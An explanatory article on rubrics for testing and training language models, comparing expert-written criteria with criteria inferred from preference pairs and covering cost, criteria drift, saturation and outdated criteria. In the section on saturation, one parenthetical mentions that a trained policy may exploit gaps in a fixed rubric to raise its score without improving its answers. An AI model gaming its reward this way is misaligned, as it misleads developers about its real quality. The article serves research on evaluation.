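# Expert-written rubrics and rubrics inferred from preference data: scaling, quality and editability

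## What is a rubric, and how does writing one differ from inferring one?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. The idea comes from educational measurement, where a rubric gives different examiners a common basis for marking the same essay. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace how rubrics spread from education to the testing and training of large language models.

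Developers of language models turned to rubrics because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs, but no such program exists for a reply to someone who asks whether their chest pain needs a trip to the hospital. A doctor can write a list of what a good reply would contain, and a second language model, usually called the judge, can check the reply for each item.

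Doctors, lawyers and chemists are expensive to hire, so researchers have looked for ways to obtain criteria without asking an expert to write them. One way is to infer them from records of which answers people preferred. It is still unsettled how far inferred criteria can replace those written by experts.

### How a rubric produces a score

Each item of a rubric is a criterion, usually a statement that an answer either meets or fails. Each criterion carries a weight, which is a number of points: positive for things the answer should contain, negative for faults. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, write the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, under a rubric of *m* criteria, as

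$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{w_1g_1+w_2g_2+\dots+w_mg_m}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the points earned minus any penalties, and the denominator is the total positive points available. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

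A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot what she should know about insulin, which her doctor wants her to start. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Her question and the four criteria below, slightly reworded, come from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a documentation page in a UK government library of AI tests. Suppose the chatbot gives two different answers.

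| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | fails | meets |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | meets | meets |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | meets | meets |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | no | yes |
| Points earned, out of 18 available | | 13 | 10 |
| Score | | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Answer B is more complete, but it loses because the invented fact carries a penalty of −8. With a penalty of −4, B would earn 14 points, score 0.78 and win.

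A score can also fall below zero. An answer that explained the need for insulin, skipped the other two topics and invented a fact would get (5 − 8)/18, or −0.17. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official HealthBench procedure, which keeps negative scores for single conversations and clips only the overall average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of each answer instead. Averaging answer A with the negative-scoring answer gives 0.28 under the first procedure and 0.36 under the second, so two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

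*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a paper on rubrics in training, says that a rubric should draw on expert knowledge, include common errors in its coverage, give factual correctness more weight than style, and use criteria that a judge can assess one at a time without outside knowledge. The last requirement fits the way judges usually work. In the implementation that Inspect Evals documents, the judge sees one criterion per call, and a single conversation may take 10 to 20 calls.

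On narrow yes-or-no items of this sort, language models make fairly good judges. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had clinicians grade three leading models' answers to five difficult cases against 184 clinician-written criteria. Three language-model judges agreed with 92.8% to 94.6% of the clinicians' 552 verdicts. These figures are raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance, and they may be higher because the clinicians rechecked their verdicts wherever two or more judges disagreed with them. The study also illustrates why weights matter, because the models met 80% to 90% of the ten criteria marked trivial but only 32% to 42% of the 108 marked critical.

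### One prompt or many, testing or training

The insulin rubric is instance-specific, meaning that it applies to only one prompt, whereas a shared rubric applies the same criteria to many prompts. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) contrasts an instance-specific criterion, which might require guidance on the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg, with a general one that requires all relevant clinical facts. A judge can apply the general criterion only if it already knows those facts. The specific criterion states what to look for, but somebody has to write new criteria for each prompt.

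*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places criteria on a scale from global principles, fixed before anyone has seen a prompt, to criteria that depend on the individual prompt. A rubric for one field, such as contract law, would fall between the two.

Rubrics are used mainly to test and train models. In testing, a developer runs a model on a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers and reports the average. In training, the score serves as a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. The judge scores each one against the rubric, and the learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Wang and colleagues used HealthBench for both, training small models on 4,500 of its prompts and testing them on 500 others.

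A bad criterion distorts a model's score in testing, but it does more damage in training, because every update pushes the model towards whatever earns points.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

An older way of rewarding open-ended answers needs no written criteria. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The prompt, the answers and the mark make up a preference pair. In the standard recipe, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model.

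The conventional reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If *y*<sup>+</sup> is the preferred answer and *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one, the probability that a person prefers *y*<sup>+</sup> is

$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+})-r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *r<sub>θ</sub>* is the network's score and *θ* stands for all its parameters. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of *P* over all pairs.

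The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning on its own. The reasons for the score can't be looked up either. The annotators may have cared about accuracy, length or a friendly tone, but whatever influenced them is now spread across a very large number of parameters, and no single parameter represents a statement such as "warns about low blood sugar."

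This also makes the reward model hard to correct. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from OpenAI. Some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Fixing this in a rubric would take one line of text. Mu and colleagues note that fixing it in preference data often means relabeling old data or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive.

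Ordinary reward models are opaque, but this may be avoidable. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a variant that splits the network's internal activity into features, each close to a single concept, and lets a user raise or lower a feature's weight. This is a form of editing, but it changes features inside a network rather than written criteria.

### Three sources of criteria

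According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, research on rubric-based rewards differs mainly in how the criteria are obtained. Three sources matter here:

- An **expert-written rubric** has criteria that people with domain knowledge wrote, or at least approved.
- A **generated rubric** comes from a language model that reads the prompt and sees no preference data.
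- An **inferred rubric** comes from preference pairs. A language model compares the answers people chose with the ones they rejected and puts into words the criteria that would explain the choices. Some methods derive the weights from the pairs as well.

Generated and inferred rubrics are easy to confuse because a language model writes both and they can look alike. They differ in the information the model works from. Chen and colleagues use this difference to separate deductive methods, which reason from a description of the task, from inductive methods, which extract criteria from samples.

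A model given only the insulin question will probably list the purpose of insulin, the signs of low blood sugar and the technique of injection. That list reflects the model's existing standard for a good answer. Suppose the model is also given two answers, one that catalogs the types of insulin and one that talks the patient through her first injection, and is told that people preferred the second. It may then propose the criterion "walks the reader through a first injection." The preference is some evidence for this criterion, and a judge can test it by applying it to the pair. If the judge picks the rejected answer, the criterion has failed to explain the choice. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs, over many such tests, in which the judge picks the answer people preferred.

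A generated rubric is limited to the information the model that wrote it already has, whereas an inferred rubric can contain information about people's wishes that the model lacked, as well as the annotators' mistakes. Evidence about one therefore does not carry over to the other. Skalnes and colleagues compare generated rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, so their results apply only to generated rubrics. Much of the published evidence on machine-made rubrics is also about generated ones, but people often cite it as if it were about inferred ones.

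### The case against expert-written rubrics

The contrast between expert-written and inferred rubrics that the following sections examine comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They write that static methods based on expert-curated rubrics "suffer from poor scalability," and they cite HealthBench and OpenAI's rule-based rewards as examples. Their alternative is to infer the criteria from preference pairs, of which they needed only 70. The result, they argue, combines the adaptability of a learned model with the transparency of rules, and its criteria are "inherently interpretable and editable." (One of their two datasets holds judgments by GPT-4 instead of people. Criteria inferred from it describe the preferences of GPT-4.)

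HealthBench is a test of medical conversation that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with weights from −10 to +10, and one subset uses 34 criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. The approach is still in use. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. Physicians developed a rubric for each case.

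In an older approach called rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues took a chatbot's policy of politely refusing unsafe requests while still answering safe ones and broke it into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology." A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply, and a weighted sum of these estimates is added to an ordinary reward model's score during training. The team fitted the weights on synthetic comparisons and labeled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the language model's instructions.

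The charge of poor scalability fits HealthBench better than it fits rule-based rewards. HealthBench needs new expert writing for each new conversation, so the charge seems fair there. Rule-based rewards reuse the same features across conversations, about 20 for each of three types of response (refuse, refuse with empathy, comply), and the team covered some 6,700 training conversations this way. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and Mu and colleagues present "ease of updating" as a strength of the method. But the rules do not scale to new domains, since rules about apologies and refusals don't help in judging a tax memo. Xie and colleagues do not separate scaling to new conversations from scaling to new domains, and their introduction calls the manual curation of rubrics "labor-intensive and non-scalable" in general.

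The wider case for inferred rubrics over expert-written ones rests on three claims. The first is that writing rubrics takes so much expert time that experts cannot keep up with new tasks and domains. The second, which other researchers have raised, is that fixed rubrics become less useful over time. This can happen through saturation, when most answers come to meet most criteria and the rubric no longer separates them, or through criteria drift, when people's own criteria change as they look at more answers. The third is that inferred rubrics can match expert-written ones while staying editable, meaning that a person can change a criterion's text or weight and get the intended change in scores. Writing criteria in plain English does not guarantee that edits will have the intended effect. For example, doubling the weight on "addresses the fear of needles" should favor answers that reassure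 the patient, but whether it does depends on how the judge interprets the criterion and which other criteria overlap with it.

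## What does it cost to have experts write rubrics for each new domain?

If every prompt needs its own rubric, the cost of expert writing is a product of four numbers, plus the cost of checking the result:

$$\text{cost}=N\times k\times h\times p+Q$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, *k* the number of experts who work on each one, *h* the hours each expert spends on it, *p* their hourly pay and *Q* the cost of quality control. No other factor in the product shrinks as *N* grows, so the thousandth rubric costs about as much as the first. This is the main reason for the complaint that expert-written rubrics do not scale.

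Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put the cost of expert work for *LexRubric*, a benchmark of open-ended questions about Chinese law, at about $154,000, or $176 per question. Three legal experts worked on each of 872 questions, and each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question, depending on its difficulty. Those 2,616 payments would total $115,366 at the lowest rate and $192,276 at the highest. The reported total matches the midpoint of $58.80 per payment, so it is probably an estimate from average pay.

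The experts wrote a reference answer for each question before writing the criteria, and their pay covers both. That pay accounts for the whole $154,000, though, so the figure seems to leave out the later quality control. The team also discarded questions whose rubrics could not separate strong answers from weak ones, which left 649 in the finished benchmark. Counting only those raises the cost to $237 per question, or about $12 per criterion.

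### How many hours a rubric takes

Most other teams report hours instead of dollars. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) had 38 professionals write 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, and each task took its author 10 to 20 hours. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human labor for 101 prompts that ask for a research report. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took about 1,200 person-hours and covers 20 financial workflows, such as credit review, with six cases each.

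*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research, has the most laborious rubrics. It has one for each of 20 research papers, written together with one of the paper's original authors. Each rubric took an expert several full days of work, and multiple weeks passed between the first reading of the paper and the final approval.

| Benchmark | Rubrics written | Reported cost or labor per rubric | What else the figure covers |
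|---|---|---|---|
| LexRubric | 872 | $176 | Reference answers |
| ProfBench | 80 | 10–20 hours | Writing the prompt, grading three answers |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 28 hours | Writing and reviewing the prompt |
| FinEvo-Bench | 20 | 60 hours | Six cases with input files and reference answers |
| PaperBench | 20 | Several full days | Studying the research paper |

All of these figures include work other than writing criteria, so they overstate what it takes to write the rubric alone. The clearest example is FinEvo-Bench, whose 60 hours per rubric include finding six real cases, removing personal details from them, assembling the files and working out the correct answers. A developer testing a model on those cases would have to do most of this under any scoring method. Simpler rubrics can also be far cheaper. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) puts a clinician's rubric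 at $29.50, against $0.02 for a generated one.

### What the money buys

A language model can write a plausible rubric for a tax question in seconds, so paying experts makes sense only if they add something. The rubrics in *PRBench*, a finance and law benchmark from the data company Scale AI (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), give a good idea of what they add. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in total. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience.

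One finance prompt is about how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum after a market shock without a forced sale of assets. An answer earns 10 points for stating the formula (high-quality liquid assets divided by the net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress), another 10 for at least three numerical early-warning signs, and 7 for the right order for drawing on secured borrowing that the bank arranged in advance. Each criterion gives the judge banking knowledge it may lack.

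Experts also decide how much each item matters. To make the weights less erratic, PRBench first placed each criterion on one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental," and then picked a number within that level's range. A critically important criterion gets 8 to 10 points and a slightly important one gets 1 to 3.

The rest of the money pays for checking the rubrics. A second expert reviewed and edited each PRBench rubric and sent comments to the author. An automated procedure then looked for criteria that broke the design rules, for example by bundling two requirements into one, and reviewers read a random sample. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked whether they agreed that each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. They agreed for 93.9% of the criteria.

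That figure is high, but it measures a fairly undemanding kind of agreement, because the reviewers saw the finished criterion, and accepting a reasonable statement is easier than coming up with it independently. The figure also doesn't measure whether a rubric left out something important, since reviewers voted only on the criteria it included. If the rate holds for the whole benchmark, another expert would reject about 1,200 of its criteria.

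Experts' first drafts often need revision. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, even though everyone who wrote them had passed a test of domain knowledge. Quality control is therefore a substantial part of the work. Deng and colleagues had a second expert try each rubric on all six cases before the team finalized its wording. For LexRubric, several experts drafted rubrics independently, and the team merged them. The team then had large, medium and small versions of the same language model answer every question, and treated a rubric as suspect if a smaller version outscored a larger one. This check relies on larger models giving better legal advice, which is a reasonable assumption on average but will sometimes be wrong. An AI tool helped find and repair the defects, and legal experts confirmed each change.

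### What a new domain, country or product adds

A new domain needs new prompts and new rubrics. Existing rubrics may also stop working in another country. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) examines how well HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations would work in Japan. The topics were mostly applicable, but the criteria were usable unchanged in only 1,956 cases (39.1%). They needed adjustment in 2,855 and did not fit at all in 189. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, has guidelines for 14 kinds of revision, such as replacing American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. Adjusting a criterion is presumably quicker than writing one, but it still requires a physician who knows Japanese practice.

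Pay varies even more than the criteria do. *LexPilot* (2026), another benchmark of Chinese legal advice, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. If LexRubric's experts earned about the same, their fees would cover three to five hours per question and more than 10,000 hours in all. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) values the time of American lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour, and that of lawyers at large firms at $1,000. At $125 an hour, LexRubric would have cost about $1.3 million.

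When a new product involves longer pieces of work, each rubric can take more hours to write and so cost more. HealthBench's chat conversations have about 10 criteria each. ResearchRubrics tests long research reports and has about 26 per prompt. PaperBench tests agents that write and run a whole codebase, and its rubrics average 416 requirements. Developers can reduce the number of rubrics they need by sharing criteria across prompts. FinEvo-Bench, for example, covers 120 tasks with only 20 rubrics.

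### Is the complaint fair?

A developer pays for an expert-written rubric once and can then apply it to any number of answers. For testing, then, it seems too strong to call the cost of expert construction "prohibitive," as Chen and colleagues do in their survey of rubrics. The LexRubric team tested 18 models on its 649 questions, so expert pay came to about $13 for each of the 11,682 answers, and each additional model lowers that figure.

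Applying a rubric is cheap because a language model does the judging. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt at replicating a paper, while their automated judge did it for about $66. ProfBench reduced the cost of running its benchmark to $12. Given these savings, a few days of expert writing seems worth the expense.

A few hundred prompts can be enough for a test, but training needs more, because a policy trained on too few may learn their particular demands instead of the general skill. At LexRubric's $176 per question, instance-specific rubrics for 100,000 training prompts would cost $17.6 million. The largest AI companies can afford that, but most hospitals and university laboratories can't, and they would have to pay again for the next field.

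Preference pairs also cost money in a specialized field, because an expert has to judge them. The best evidence on the relative cost comes from Yang and colleagues, who had 51 practicing lawyers evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. On some tasks the lawyers scored each answer with a rubric, and on others they chose the better of two answers. At $125 an hour, the median rubric score cost $9.85 (4.73 minutes) and the median comparison cost $4.00 (1.92 minutes).

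These prices cover only the use of a rubric, because the lawyers worked with rubrics that other lawyers had already written for the legal AI company Harvey. In practice, a language model usually applies the rubric, and experts spend their time writing it. By a rough estimate from these timings, a lawyer working at the median speed could judge more than 850 pairs in the 28 hours that go into an average ResearchRubrics prompt. At that speed, judging the 70 pairs from which Xie and colleagues inferred their criteria would take a little over two hours and cost about $280. So few pairs may not be enough for legal memos, and criteria inferred from old cases can't include the facts of a new one.

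The quick judgments were at least as accurate as the rubric scores. Yang and colleagues had a model write answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons favored the higher level 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for their rubric scores. But the better answers also tended to be longer. After another experiment that reversed the lengths, the team estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of this association may be legitimate, since thorough legal work takes space, but the lawyers may also have been faster partly because they simply favored the longer text.

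Preference labels from people without professional training cost even less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect reward-model data, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, a small fraction of the lawyers' $4.00. The savings from preference data therefore depend heavily on whether a field needs experts to judge the answers.

### Expensive work and scarce people

High cost and a shortage of qualified people are separate problems, and which one applies depends on the benchmark. ResearchRubrics took many hours of work, but its "experts" were people with a strong background in science or engineering who knew how to design tasks. They chose topics they knew and did not need to be specialists in each one. A developer with a larger budget could hire more such people fairly easily.

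PaperBench is at the other extreme. More money would have helped only a little, because each research paper has only a few authors, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted.

Professional fields fall somewhere in between. ProfBench's developers often paid experts more per hour than a full-time job in the same field would, yet they still describe people such as physics PhDs with industry experience as difficult to recruit. Selection narrows the pool further. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark across several professions, required at least three years of practice, an examination and a trial task, and excluded candidates whose work was weak or inconsistent. HealthBench's 262 physicians covered only one profession.

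Quality control makes the shortage worse, because a rubric's reviewer should know the same narrow field as its author. PRBench has 182 professionals, and its prompts concern 114 countries and dependencies, so there are fewer than two professionals for each on average. It may be difficult to find even one person qualified to write a rubric about a small country's tax law, and the review requires a second.

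Inferring rubrics from preference data takes less of each specialist's time than having them write rubrics. A busy surgeon is more likely to agree to compare answers for an hour than to write rubrics for a week. Specialists are still needed to make the comparisons, because an annotator who doesn't know the correct dose may well prefer the answer that gets it wrong.

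## Why does a fixed rubric lose value over time?

A fixed rubric may stop working because people change their minds about what they want, because the answers improve until nearly all of them pass, or because the facts behind the criteria change. Paying for a rubric once is good value only if it keeps working. A generated or inferred rubric that nobody updates can age in the same ways. If inferred rubrics have an advantage here, it is that they may be cheaper to replace.

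### People learn what they want by grading

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. A model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. The developer then marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen picks the check, either code or an instruction to a judge model, that agrees best with those marks.

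Nine practitioners with experience building language-model products each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They had to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

Some participants added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people initially marked down any output that included an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink the hashtag rule after finding outputs that listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike."

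The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but they found out what their criteria were by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Grading first did not solve this, because people kept refining their criteria and sometimes went back to change earlier grades. The grades were also an imperfect record of preferences, since one participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with previous ones.

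Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants changed them in response to the particular outputs they saw. This is a conjecture, since each participant had only one short session. Participants were also judging a task they had just been given, whereas a dietitian with 20 years of practice probably starts with firmer views.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) tested people with that kind of experience. Five dietitians and five math teachers wrote criteria after reading only a prompt, then revised them after reading three models' answers. Ten lay users and five language models did the same. The experts started with firm views, and the dietitians immediately set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, but both groups of experts still added criteria after reading the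 answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they had read the models' answers, when they wrote an average of 4.2.

Some of the additions corrected mistakes. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other additions seemed to copy the answers on the screen, such as a new requirement for a bulleted list of foods. The criteria of experts, lay users and models also became more alike at this stage, because all three were describing features of the same answers.

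Szymanski and colleagues therefore question how much of this drift is genuine. Some of it may resemble overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any answers, then review the answers for errors. They did not test whether the later criteria gave better scores, so the question remains open. Either way, a rubric shaped by one model's answers may fit the next model's less well. For example, a criterion that bans recommending the paleo diet won't catch a model that recommends a different fad diet.

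### Do people's standards really move?

Two later studies avoid part of this problem by having people judge something that does not change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but each person also rated one human-written idea in both rounds. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. Individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's score could be noise.

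The importance of originality, clarity and other qualities in the overall ratings did not change significantly. The team had tuned the AI system's selection of ideas to the first round of ratings. Its new selections scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged idea gained more than that. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain from tuning disappears after correcting for drift. The result is also compatible with no drift and a lot of noise. Because everyone rated the same eight qualities both times, the study could not detect new criteria of the kind that were so common with EvalGen.

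*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of rising standards. It uses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

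Returning voters, whom the team tracked by network address, became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Their standard for an acceptable answer had risen, but in 2024, when people did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Voters wrote their own prompts, so harder questions could explain part of the increase in harshness, although it hardly shrank when the team controlled for the prompts' language, length and difficulty.

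This suggests that criteria that set a minimum standard, such as "gives at least three warning signs," will lose value faster than preference pairs, which record which of two answers was judged better. However, people's reasons for their preferences may have changed even if the ranking of models stayed the same, and an inferred rubric is supposed to capture those reasons.

### Saturation

A rubric can also wear out while everyone's standards stay the same. Once every answer gets full marks, the rubric can't rank them. This is a particular problem in training, where the algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. (A policy may also learn to exploit gaps in a fixed rubric, which raises its score without improving its answers.)

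*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* shows rubrics starting to saturate. It studies Hyperscribe, software from Canvas Medical that turns the audio of a doctor's visit into updates to the patient's chart. The team collected 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic. For each case, two of 20 clinicians independently wrote a rubric, for a total of 1,646 rubrics.

A clinician compared three to five AI-written notes on the case, marked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. A judge scored each of those two notes three times against the rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Only about half of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created passed, and the team selected the final set from those.

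The team then used each of seven versions of Hyperscribe to produce ten notes for every case. The median score was about 84% for the first four versions. It rose to about 95% with the fifth, when the team switched to newer language models, and stayed there. From then on, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%.

To find out whether different rubrics ranked the notes alike, the team used Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. It takes every possible pair of notes and checks whether both rubrics put the two notes in the same order:

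$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs in the same order, *D* the number in opposite orders and *n* the number of notes. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Ten notes make 45 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.55 means that the rubrics put about 35 pairs in the same order and 10 in opposite orders. For a tau of 0.38, the counts are 31 and 14.

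The team compared the two clinicians' rubrics with each other and with one that OpenAI's o3 model generated for the same case. The table gives the medians.

| Hyperscribe version | Score | Tau, clinician and clinician | Tau, clinician and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
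| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

On the early versions, a clinician's rubric agreed better with another clinician's than with o3's. On the last three, it agreed with o3's as well or better. The team gives two reasons for the change. One is "ceiling compression", in which most notes score near the maximum, so the differences between them are small and any two rubrics agree less about their order. The other is that the generated rubrics improved. Ceiling compression should have lowered clinicians' agreement with o3 as well, but that agreement rose slightly, which the team attributes to the better rubrics.

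That second explanation is doubtful, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and those rubrics did not change between versions. Their agreement with the clinicians' rubrics improved on newer notes, perhaps because o3's criteria happened to cover the faults that remained. The improvement was also uneven, since agreement was higher on version 3 than on version 7. Averaged over the early and late versions, clinicians' agreement with each other fell by about 0.12 and their agreement with o3 rose by about 0.06. So o3's rubrics caught up mostly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other.

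The clinicians spent 919 hours on the work over five months, while o3 generated 823 rubrics for about $14 in total. The comparison somewhat favors o3, because its rubrics did not have to pass the best-against-worst test. Still, replacing the clinicians' 1,646 rubrics after saturation would cost nearly $49,000 at $29.50 each, while a new set from o3 would cost almost nothing. The study doesn't show whether a new set would separate the better notes.

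These results come from one product, and its maker funded the study and employs several of the researchers. The rubrics assess whether a note records the visit faithfully, not whether the patient received good care. The study also provides no direct evidence about inferred rubrics, because o3 saw the transcript and the patient's records but not which notes the clinicians preferred. The clinicians' choices of best and worst notes are in effect preference pairs, so someone could infer rubrics from them and compare the results.

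A more demanding rubric takes longer to saturate. In the clinical reasoning study by Ismail, Chen and Merali, leading models met most of the trivial criteria but well under half of the critical ones. Such a rubric can still distinguish between better models, although its trivial criteria are nearly useless for this.

### Facts and rules change

A criterion can also become wrong. If a legal rubric awards points for a particular tax threshold and a new law changes it, the correct answer may lose points. Medical criteria can become outdated in the same way. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench prompt in which an emergency physician asks about "new" updates to the guidelines for treating cardiac arrest, so the right answer depends on when the physician asks.

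The best measurements of this problem concern tests with short reference answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge and picked out the questions whose answers can change. One test from 2023, for example, still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Depending on the test, 24% to 64% of the reference answers to such questions disagreed with what an automated web search found in July 2025. GPT-4o mini gave a current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions. The search was right only about 90% of the time, so some of the disagreements are probably search errors.

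Expert-written rubrics may be less exposed, because many of their criteria concern things like clarity or asking the right follow-up question. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, checks all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 had direct support and 28 (under 3%) contradicted the guidelines. The true number of contradictions could be smaller, because the check relied on a language model with an estimated error rate of up to 3%. The count also doesn't separate criteria that became outdated from those that were wrong from the start.

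It is hard to find published cases in which a benchmark rubric became wrong because guidance changed and was then corrected. *JHealthBench-L* is the closest well-documented revision, though it responded to a change of country. Japanese physicians revised the criteria for 79 HealthBench conversations. One criterion penalized wrong statements about the ingredients of a cough syrup. The Japanese product has different ingredients, so changing only the product name would have made the criterion penalize a correct statement. Its logic had to change too.

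The team scored 18 models with the revised criteria and with a plain translation of the originals. The judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same thing again. But roughly nine in ten pairs of models stayed in the same order (tau = 0.817). If criteria that go out of date behave similarly, a benchmark could contain many wrong criteria while its leaderboard still looks sensible, though training on those criteria would be riskier.

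A language model with web search drafted the changes for the revision. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, but they still had to check every one. Updating a rubric for a new guideline could work similarly, as long as somebody knows which criteria the guideline affects.

HealthBench's criteria are difficult to update when medical evidence changes because, as *GAPS* (2025) points out, they have no formal link to that evidence. *GAPS* instead has a model generate criteria from guidelines, so that each one has a source. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a way to find what has changed by comparing old and current editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) counts a guideline change only if it alters what a doctor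 should do in the same situation, so stronger wording alone doesn't qualify.

Preference data doesn't solve this problem by itself. If doctors preferred an answer in 2023 because it followed the guideline of the time, a rubric inferred from their choice may reward outdated advice.

### What a fixed rubric is still good for

With a fixed rubric, a developer can compare scores from different versions of a system. Canvas Medical could tell that Hyperscribe improved at version 5 because the same criteria applied to every version. If the clinicians had made their rubrics stricter at that point, the median score might have stayed at 84% despite the improvement.

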